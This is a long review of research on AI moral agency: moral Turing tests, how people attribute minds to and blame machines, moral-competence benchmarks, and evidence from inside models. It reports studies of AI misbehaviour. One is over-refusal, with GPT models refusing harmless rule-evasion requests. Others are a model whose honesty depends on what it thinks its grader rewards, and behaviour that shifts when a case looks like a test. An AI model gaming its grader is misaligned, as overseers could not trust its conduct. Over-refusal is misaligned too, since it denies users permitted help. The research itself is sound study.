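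In the first part of the experiment, people were not told that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they chose which passage was more intelligent, which was more trustworthy, which they agreed with more, and so on, or said that they had no preference. GPT-4 passed by the comparative standard. On average, it won about three more pairs out of ten than the students did on intelligence, two more on agreement and one more on virtue, and neither came out ahead on compassion.

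GPT-4's lead was consistent across people but small for moral qualities. Someone who found GPT-4 more virtuous in three of ten pairs, the student more virtuous in two, and had no preference in the other five would be close to the average.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for a passage about setting a fire to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore failed the original version of the test. When participants said how the passages differed, 70 per cent mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. In their written comments, 68 per cent of participants described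 GPT-4 at least once as more rational or less emotional. Participants gave these explanations after learning that a chatbot had written one of the passages, so the explanations may not describe what they actually noticed.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better than the human ones, as Allen, Varner and Zinser feared. One result from the same study counts against this. People preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for moral offences than for breaches of convention, but identified them slightly less often, at about 70 per cent compared with 73. If quality had been the main clue, people should have identified GPT-4 more often for the moral offences. This is weak evidence, because there were only five acts of each kind, but length and vocabulary seem at least as likely as quality to have been the clue.

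The design also leaves out much of what makes Turing's game demanding. Turing's judge can ask unexpected questions and follow up on weak answers, but the judges in this study could not question GPT-4. However, the researchers did not tell GPT-4 to pose as a person, so the complaint about deception has little force against this study.

### Style and substance

In a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), Warren, Nichols and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high ratings to its style. Summarising the reply in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), Liew, Tan and colleagues write that specialised language can predispose people to see a machine as morally superior.

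This is hard to settle because the same words can affect both an answer's style and its reasoning. In the robbery passages, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader might prefer GPT-4's answer because it sounds educated, or because a violated right explains why threatening someone is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. An experimenter could separate the two by having each answer rewritten in the other's style and checking whether the ratings follow the reasons or the wording.

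For *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) gave 60 scenarios, some with no moral content, to 30 people and to two older models from the GPT-3.5 family. A further 230 people then read a selection of the answers and said whether a person or a machine had written each one and whether they agreed with it. These readers earned a small bonus for each correct identification. According to the version published in 2026, they were right 64 per cent of the time for the earlier model and 71 per cent for the later one, so the later, better model was, if anything, easier to spot. One giveaway was the word "appropriate", because the models tended to repeat the wording of the question.

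The researchers then had GPT-3.5 make the earlier model's answers look more human by shortening them and adding typing errors. For "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case, people's accuracy in identifying who had written an answer fell below 60 per cent, though it stayed above chance. People had tended to agree more with the machines than with other people on these dilemmas, and this preference disappeared with the rewritten answers. This seems to give only weak support to the reply to Aharoni, because the preference had been statistically significant only for the later model, whose answers were not rewritten. Length, typing errors and use of the first person also mostly did not affect whether people agreed with an answer, though they did affect who people thought had written it.

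Another possible explanation for the preference is that some readers simply favored answers that rejected personal harm, which the later model gave more often than people did. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement by averaging two answers, one about the verdict and one about the justification, and readers tended to disagree with justifications that mentioned saving lives or counting deaths.

### Newer comparisons and the effect of a label

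Two later studies compared models with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, his advice column in the New York Times. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The model may have had an unfair advantage, since some of the columns could have been in its training text.

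Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that the two sets of advice would read alike. People found the two about equally useful when they rated them separately, and chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time when they saw both. Eleven academics and members of the clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but a group that small could easily produce this figure by chance. Because GPT-4 was imitating Appiah's style, its results are hard to attribute to more impressive writing. But people were judging how useful the advice was, which is quite different from judging whether its source is moral.

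Knowing who wrote an answer also changes how people judge it. In Garcia's experiment, people agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. This may reflect prejudice against machines, or some people may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to a machine. Meincke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly assigning 642 people to see the sources or not. People preferred the human advice 46.3 per cent of the time when the sources were hidden and 53.2 per cent when they were shown. A third group was asked, before seeing any advice, whom they would rather consult, and 72.6 per cent of their answers favoured a human expert. A machine's result can therefore depend on a label that has no bearing on how it reached its answer.

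All of these models date from 2022 to 2024, so the identification rates provide little evidence of how well people would detect a current model that was trying to pass as human.

### Attributing minds to machines and companies

A Moral Turing Test for companies would be pointless, because people write a company's letters. Samsung's apology for its phones, for example, sounds human because a person signed it. Psychologists have instead asked what kinds of mind people think groups have, using methods they also apply to machines.

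The best-known study of this kind is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They asked over 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. Most of the variation in the answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called "experience" and "agency". Experience includes feeling pain, hunger and fear. Agency covers self-control, planning and telling right from wrong, so it requires more than acting on goals. People rated the baby high in experience but low in agency, and God the reverse. They rated the robot very low in experience and slightly higher in agency.

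These dimensions correspond to the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. People thought a character would deserve more punishment for causing a death if they saw more agency in it, and they would mind hurting it more if they saw more experience in it. Liew and colleagues report that people now generally credit chatbots such as ChatGPT with moderate agency and minimal experience.

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) found a similar split for companies when they asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People found "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product" natural but "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy" strange. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups but are reluctant to ascribe feelings to them. A later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues found people in Hong Kong more willing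 than Americans to ascribe feelings to groups, so the reluctance may be partly cultural. How a sentence sounds is also only indirect evidence of what people believe, since many people say that a company is "worried about" a lawsuit without thinking that the company feels anything.

Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2012) found that the more mind people attributed to a group as a whole, the less they attributed to each member. People also saw groups with more of a collective mind as more cohesive and more responsible for what they did together. These findings are only about how people perceive groups. If the board that approved the safeguard has a judgment of its own, its directors are no less able to think.

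### Blaming machines

People are more willing to blame machines than many philosophers would expect. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer asked 513 participants to judge an agent that knowingly risks serious harm. Some participants read that the agent was a person, others that it was a company or similar group, and others that it was a robot. They blamed all three to a fairly similar degree. Participants also said that the robot knew of the risk, and most did not choose the option of saying that it "knew" only in a metaphorical sense. In a companion study, participants blamed a more sophisticated AI system more, and the results suggested that they blamed its human user less.

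In Aharoni's survey, people rated the chance that a computer could ever become conscious at 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the extent to which AI systems should be "held responsible for the information they share" at 3.52. These answers suggest that many people do not think responsibility requires consciousness, though some may have meant only that the system's maker should correct it or pay for the damage.

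Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot and then to rate it. People who found the chatbot more humanlike or more alive also saw it as more autonomous, and those who saw it as more autonomous thought it better able to tell right from wrong. People who found it likeable or intelligent also rated it as more moral, but not as more autonomous. Everyone gave all their ratings in one sitting about an imagined conversation, so a generally good or bad impression may have affected every answer.

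### What the ratings are evidence for

No account of moral agency that philosophers have defended includes likeability as a criterion. If ratings of a chatbot's morality rise with its charm, a developer could raise them by making the chatbot warmer, without changing how it responds to reasons. A company could similarly raise its own ratings through better public relations. The ratings therefore have poor construct validity as measures of moral agency.

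Blind comparison has a related weakness. Aharoni's participants had to say which "responder" was more virtuous after reading one paragraph from each. A student who copied an answer from an ethics textbook would have done well too, and the high rating would have reflected the textbook's reasons rather than the student's character. Aharoni and colleagues raise the possibility that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning persuasive talk produced without regard for truth.

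Researchers who study blame usually tell participants what the machine can do. When participants read that a robot knew of a risk and then blame it, their answers are useful evidence about the concept of blame. For example, if most people blame a robot that they think feels nothing, that is some evidence against philosophers who say that the ordinary idea of blame requires feelings. But a survey cannot establish whether a real system knew of a risk, so a tester has to find that out another way.

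Ratings are much better evidence of how people will behave. A hospital that plans to introduce an AI adviser has good reason to find out whether patients will trust it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people give weight to such advice. If people also blame sophisticated systems more and their users less, an organisation can predict who will escape criticism when something goes wrong, whether or not they should.

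### Whether social practice makes moral agents

Some philosophers would object to this way of judging the ratings because it assumes that moral status is a fact about the machine that people may or may not detect. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2009 that people already hold one another responsible based on appearances, since nobody can inspect another person's mind. He suggested looking at how artificial agents appear to people and what they do in social life. David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), argues that people first respond to something as a companion or a mere object, and only afterwards look for properties to justify the response. On this relational view, an entity's moral status depends at least partly on how people relate to it.

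The view has some appeal because people have to decide how to treat machines even though philosophers have not agreed on which properties matter or how to detect them. However, much of the relational literature concerns moral patients, and extending the view to moral agents needs a further argument. A family may be able to make a robot dog matter morally by cherishing it, but it is harder to see how scolding the dog could make it able to act for moral reasons.

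Blame sometimes helps to create the ability to recognise and act on reasons. Parents blame a four-year-old for hitting her brother before she fully understands why it was wrong, and the blame helps her to understand. Companies may likewise set up ethics committees because the public blames them. But blame would be pointless in these cases if the ability never developed, which fits the view that the ability is what matters for moral agency.

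The main objection to the relational view is that a whole community can be wrong. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy hanged a sow for killing a child. If social practice determined moral agency, the sow was a moral agent in Falaise, and anyone there who said that pigs cannot be guilty was mistaken. A relational theorist can reply that practices include standards for correcting them, and that the court misapplied ideas about guilt that its members accepted in other cases. This reply is reasonable, but those standards will probably concern what pigs can understand and control, so moral agency would again depend on the capacities that relational theorists hoped to do without.

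We can also use the purpose of a practice to tell when it has gone wrong. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* points out that holding officials to account works because they respond to penalties, since they value their rank, income and freedom. Penalties would not influence a system that values none of these. The paper adds that beliefs about AI can be self-fulfilling. If a benefits office assumes that nobody can hold an AI system's decisions to account, it may buy a system that keeps no proper records, which makes the assumption true.

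## Testing moral competence in language models

A language model may give good moral advice only because it has learned what good advice sounds like. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models do more than this. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that people who talk of "moral expertise" in models presume a capacity that nobody has a test for.

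Suppose a landlord opens a letter addressed to his tenant, and two people say this was wrong. One remembers a leaflet on tenants' rights, and the other is thinking about the tenant's lack of consent. If they then learn that the tenant was abroad and had asked the landlord to open her post, the person thinking about consent will change her answer, but the one who remembered the leaflet may not.

### Three obstacles and a proposed test

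Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence, one of which they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the problem that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Models have plenty of material to imitate because their training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them.

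Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality, the roadmap's term for the way many considerations interact in a moral judgment. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so an answer that is fine in one setting may be offensive in another.

The remedy starts with new cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The news article *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes the roadmap's example, in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the son's genetic half-sibling. The case looks like incest, but nobody has sex with a relative and no child is conceived by close relatives, so the usual objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemns the donation as incest is probably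 matching words. A competent model might still raise concerns specific to this case, such as whether the son felt able to refuse.

The next step is to ask the same question in different words and formats. Someone who thinks the landlord was wrong to open the letter should think so whether they choose from a list or write a short reply. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on which of these two formats was used.

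The tester then changes one feature of a case at a time, including some features that should matter morally and some that should not. May's example of an irrelevant feature is the day of the week, because deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. The case of the landlord's letter has four versions.

| | The tenant asked him to open her post | The tenant told him not to |
|---|---|---|
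| The letter came on Tuesday | Acceptable | Wrong |
| The letter came on Friday | Acceptable | Wrong |

To pass, a model must change its answer when consent changes and keep it when only the weekday changes. A model that always answers "wrong" fails the first requirement, and one that changes its answer whenever any detail changes fails the second. A model that guesses at random gets all four versions right one time in sixteen, so a tester needs several sets of cases. With three independent sets, the chance of a perfect score by guessing is 1 in 4,096.

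The tester also has to ask each question many times, because a model's answers to the same prompt often vary. If a model outputs "wrong" in 14 of 20 attempts at the Tuesday version and 12 of 20 at the Friday version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A feature's relevance depends on the rest of the case. If the tenant had said, "Open anything that comes on a Friday, because that's when the hospital writes," the weekday would determine which mail to open. A tester could add this sentence to find out whether a model has learned that weekdays never matter or understands why they usually don't.

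Pluralism remains a problem for these tests. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative. In *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford class notes, a student asks how anyone would define a culturally acceptable range of answers and what to do when people disagree about it. The weekday comparison avoids some of this difficulty, because people who disagree about a landlord's rights can still agree that the day of the week is irrelevant to them. Other features are more contentious. People disagree, for example, about whether it matters that the landlord is the tenant's uncle.

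Researchers can also compare the general principles a model endorses with its verdicts on specific cases. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues did this in 2024 to test whether language models are moral hypocrites. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of vignettes, each describing a violation of one of the values the questionnaire covers. Both models were fairly consistent within the questionnaire and within the vignettes, but the values they endorsed did not match how they judged the cases. Developers have since replaced both models, so the result matters mainly as a warning that a questionnaire score may not predict how a model will judge specific cases.

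### Finding what matters in a messy case

The story about the landlord is short, and nearly every word bears on the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that stories like this leave the model much less to work out. The writer has already left out irrelevant details, chosen words such as "steal" that signal what is at stake, and ended with a question that calls for a judgment. In ordinary life, people have to notice a moral problem before they can think about it.

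Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing their importance, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and recognising what further information would help. Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) answered them, and 22 members of the public answered three each. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each ability.

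The second experiment used 12 new vignettes adapted from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also added professional philosophers as a comparison group, and 586 people judged the answers. The table lists the models that differed from the public.

| Ability | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
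|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o did better | No differences |
| Reaching a judgment | Llama 3.3 did better | No differences |
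| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better | Gemini 1.5 Flash did better |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences are modest. They used a statistical model that turns many paired comparisons into a single ranking. Its estimates imply that, for identifying features, judges would prefer GPT-4o's answers to the public's about 58 per cent of the time in the published cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41 per cent of the time in the new ones. The comparison also favoured the public, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette but used the first answer that each model gave. It therefore understates the models' relative performance on both sets of cases.

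The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Training in philosophy may add little when the subject is an everyday quarrel, or the people judging the answers may not have been able to see what it adds. If they couldn't, they might have missed other differences in quality too.

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The irrelevant details may have distracted the models, or the models may have done well on the published cases because they had seen them in training. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, describes a later experiment from the same laboratory that tests the first explanation. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and had models list the relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript, and asked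 again. The two lists largely agreed, although the distractions badly confused one very small model.

This is good evidence that irrelevant details no longer mislead capable models. It is weaker evidence that the models identify the relevant features, because a model that overlooks the tenant's consent in both versions of a story also produces matching lists. Lazar says that models are now better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of written cases, but comparing a model's lists with each other cannot establish that.

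Other evidence suggests that distractions still affect models' verdicts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two results are compatible, because a model might list the same relevant features after reading about someone's bad morning and still judge the landlord more harshly.

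### Why an answer key fails

Kilov and colleagues had no answer key, so they relied on people's preferences. Many earlier tests had one, usually the verdict that most people gave. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that tests focused on whether models match human judgments may not assess the moral reasoning that models need to advise people or act for them.

A model can score well on a moral test by learning which answers are popular. Suppose that in every case on a test, 60 per cent of people give one answer and 40 per cent give the other. If the majority answer counts as correct, the average person scores 60 per cent. A model that has learned only which answer is more common scores 100 per cent, but this does not show that it is more moral than the people it copied. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes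 a number smaller, and a system that perfectly predicted their answers would reproduce the mistake.

A verdict also doesn't include the reasons for it, as the example of the two people who condemned the landlord shows. Many hard cases also have no agreed verdict to use as the correct answer. Lazar follows Rawls in thinking that reasonable people disagree about deep moral questions, so his group asks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning that it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range.

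The case against answer keys is strongest for contested questions. A tester can mark a model down for approving of torture as entertainment without a theory of pluralism, and a test of clear cases could still identify a dangerous model. The standard of reasonableness also raises a problem, because someone has to decide where the range of acceptable answers ends. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tries to avoid this problem by looking for structural conditions of competence instead of comparing a model with people. Changing one feature of a case at a time is a similar approach, because testers have to agree only on which features matter, not on the verdict.

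### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) also uses a marking scheme, but applies it to reasoning. In about three fifths of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide what to do itself. In one of the advice cases, a user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care.

Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. Nearly two fifths of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. Others concern whether the reasoning is clear, whether it explains how the considerations relate to each other, and whether the answer is helpful and avoids harm.

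Scores run from 0, for an answer that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100, for the reverse. Suppose the scheme for the unappealing meal had three criteria: recognising that the friend cooked out of affection (+3), weighing honesty against kindness (+2), and recommending a cruel reply (−1). An answer that mentions the affection, doesn't discuss honesty and doesn't recommend a cruel reply gets three points for the first criterion and one for avoiding the last. That is four of the six available points, for a score of 67.

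High marks for avoiding harm are weak evidence of moral competence because an answer can earn them by leaving things out. Even a blank answer would earn one point for not being cruel, though it would fail the criteria about reasoning. The evidence is especially weak for models that developers have trained to be cautious.

The researchers had thousands of criteria to check for every model, so they used another model, GPT-oss-120b, as the grader. They compared its grades with those of human experts on 100 dilemmas and found it nearly as accurate as GPT-5, the best grader they tried, at about an eightieth of the cost. Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so a stricter version of the benchmark divides a model's score by the average length of its answers in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 30.

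*MoReBench* tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss and Qwen3. It concludes that their moral reasoning was lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. In a separate set of 150 cases, models had to reason within five ethical theories, and they favoured some of these, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

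### The case for a higher mark

Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underrates models because the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might contain, while the models had to write an analysis. A thoughtful essay on the unappealing meal will leave out many points its writer could have made, so a missing point doesn't show that the writer was unaware of it.

The researchers therefore had seven models write their own marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. The benchmark's automated marker then checked how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes covered, taking the weights into account.

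| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the philosophers' scheme that its scheme covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' scheme than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. Either nearly every model has the relevant knowledge, or the measure is too easy to score well on. A list can cover much of the scheme with stock phrases such as "considers the interests of everyone affected". It would help to know how much a list written for a completely different dilemma would cover.

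Zhu and Lazar then looked for considerations that only one side had included. They used 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and schemes by 11 models:

- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4
- from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2 Pro and Qwen 3.5 397B

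Across all the comparisons, they counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

Much of the difference comes from points about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models made 2,559 of these points and the philosophers made 542. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The philosophers made slightly more points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878). Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

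The last argument is that many of the philosophers' criteria didn't follow the instructions, which asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, each about a single aspect. Many instead combined several demands or expected one particular line of argument. When a philosopher and a model wrote criteria that made roughly the same point, the same answers met the philosopher's version 81.4 per cent of the time and the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time.

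Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to rewrite every criterion it flagged as too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the changes. The rewrite altered 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark. They then rescored the 11 models and two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The new scores are hard to interpret because a vaguer criterion is easier to meet. For example, a philosopher's criterion might require an answer to explain how the friend's feelings should affect what the user says, while the rewritten version requires only that it consider those feelings. More answers will meet the rewritten version, but the original may have been the better test of reasoning. The models' scores were also close together. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised benchmark barely distinguishes a very small model from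 one of the leading models of early 2026.

Zhu and Lazar make a more convincing point when they say that, without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person would get. *MoReBench* does give a rough comparison. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of its dilemmas, and those meant to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 out of 1, or 0.55 when they argued for the opposite conclusion. The two averages are close, which suggests that the marking doesn't favour one conclusion over the other. If good experts fall so far short of full marks, a model that does so may not be reasoning badly.

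The original benchmark and the reply therefore leave open whether models are bad at moral reasoning or as good at it as philosophers. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured, written dilemmas. They say that marking schemes of this kind cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning, and that their results don't show whether models make their judgments for the right reasons.

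### When the model has to act on the difference

A morally competent model has to list the relevant considerations and also treat cases differently when those considerations differ. Some recent models don't do the second. In a 2026 study that Lazar summarises, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar collected requests for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would have harmed nobody. In the control cases, refusing was clearly justified.

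OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok was equally undiscriminating but erred toward helping, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart. Lazar blames the way developers train the models rather than a lack of ability. This seems plausible, because a model may be able to explain why a rule is unjust and still refuse to help anyone evade it. A test that only asked the model to discuss the rule would miss that refusal.

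Judgments also have to fit together across many cases. Lazar calls this coherence, and distinguishes it from consistency (giving the same answer to the same question) and robustness (giving the same answer when something irrelevant changes). He, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested coherence with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each slightly more worth choosing than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one person's eyesight to saving a thousand people's. Models agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time.

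The researchers then made each model choose between a rung of the ladder and an unrelated statement, such as rebuilding a school. They ran every comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the statements in half of the runs. A model with coherent values should choose the rung more often, or at least no less often, as the number of people rises. The best models did so in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So a model can rank saving a thousand people's sight above saving a hundred people's, yet choose the thousand over rebuilding the school less often than it chooses the hundred. Lazar cautions that the test measures stated preferences and was not meant to predict what models would do in practice.

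Nearly all of this evidence concerns written cases. Zhu and Lazar mention EgoNormia, a test based on first-person video, in which models did far worse than people at judging what social norms required. Lazar's group found many of EgoNormia's multiple-choice questions ambiguous and is building an alternative from 190 labelled clips. The newest models in Zhu and Lazar's study date from early 2026, so its results may understate what the latest models can do. The evidence supports the view that the tested models are fairly good at saying what matters in a written case, but that their verdicts and actions follow from it less consistently.

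### What passing would show about agency

A model would pass every test of this kind if it handled new cases, ignored irrelevant details such as the wording and the weekday, took consent into account, and made consistent judgments. Passing would be good evidence of receptivity, Fischer and Ravizza's term for recognising reasons. It would also suggest that the model has some of the abilities on Hills's list, such as drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

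A right answer in a vignette would be much weaker evidence of reactivity, the disposition to act on the reasons one recognises, than of the ability to recognise them. Lazar says that his group has mostly not studied reactivity in models. To test it, an experimenter could put a model in charge of an office's post, tell it to clear the backlog quickly, and include a letter whose addressee has asked that nobody else open it. A model that gives the right answer in a vignette may still open the letter when it has a backlog to clear.

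One failure would not show that a model lacks moral competence, since people are inconsistent too. Lazar replies that institutions and other people help limit human inconsistency, and that AI systems may lack equivalent supports. This is a good reason to hold a model to a higher standard before relying on it, but it doesn't show that an inconsistent model cannot be a moral agent.

The word "competence" can also lead readers to overestimate what a pass shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve the word for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models are not competent in that strong sense. The tests measure only how a model's answers depend on the facts of a case. Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine, which responds to moral reasons only by deferring to other people's judgments,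 could pass all of them if it deferred to the right people. Researchers would have to examine the process that produces a model's answers to find out whether it is doing something similar.

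## Evidence from inside language models

Suppose a language model handling an office's post leaves a letter sealed, as its addressee asked. It may have done so because of her request, but it might also have done so because the envelope was marked "private", because its training had rewarded caution, or because the situation looked like a test. A tester can rule out some of these explanations by changing the case, for instance by using a plain envelope. Others are harder to rule out because they predict the same behaviour as a moral reason in nearly every case a tester can construct.

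A language model may do whatever it expects to earn a good grade. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and those scores determine its rewards. If the grader rewards respect for people's wishes, a model that pursues good grades will respect them too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leaders demand honesty. The other read that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders demand finishing the task at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

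A copy that keeps its promise because it promised should do so whichever documents it has read. The researchers tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The documents had little effect on an early version, but a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The result may not hold for finished models, but it shows that a model can keep promises for reasons other than respect for them, and that detecting this may require access to the model as well as its answers.

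### Reasons before and after the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the MoralLens study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected chains of thought on 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and varied in age, gender, fitness and social status.

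The researchers read about 100 replies and listed 16 kinds of reason. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they appealed to outcomes, such as saving the most lives. The other eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another model sorted the replies into these kinds, and its labels mostly matched the human ones.

On average, 52.6 per cent of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before choosing, and 61.5 per cent when they chose first and explained afterwards. The reasons given before choosing were almost evenly split, with deontological reasons in the majority only for dilemmas about gender and, narrowly, social status. Samway and colleagues therefore overstate the change a little when they describe it as a shift from deontological to consequentialist reasons.

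The models' choices also changed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they answered first. When they explained afterwards, they therefore talked more about outcomes but saved fewer people. The later explanations may have been invented, or different choices may need different justifications. Saving one doctor instead of five criminals can't be justified by the number of lives saved, but it can be justified by the doctor's future contribution to society, which also counts as a consequentialist reason. Treating everyone equally counts as a deontological reason, but it can also favor saving five people rather than one, and models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often.

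Reasons that models gave before choosing predicted their choices better than reasons they gave afterwards. This makes sense because a model produces its reply a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning can therefore affect an answer only if it comes first. But the researchers found these correlations by comparing models with each other, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish causality.

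### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

A stated reason is plausible if it would justify the answer, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Hall's survey trick showed that people often give plausible reasons that aren't faithful, so a model's fluency is weak evidence that its stated reasons are faithful.

One way to test faithfulness is to alter the reasoning. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step with a false statement and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes:

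faithfulness of a step = log p(answer | question, original reasoning) − log p(answer | question, altered reasoning)

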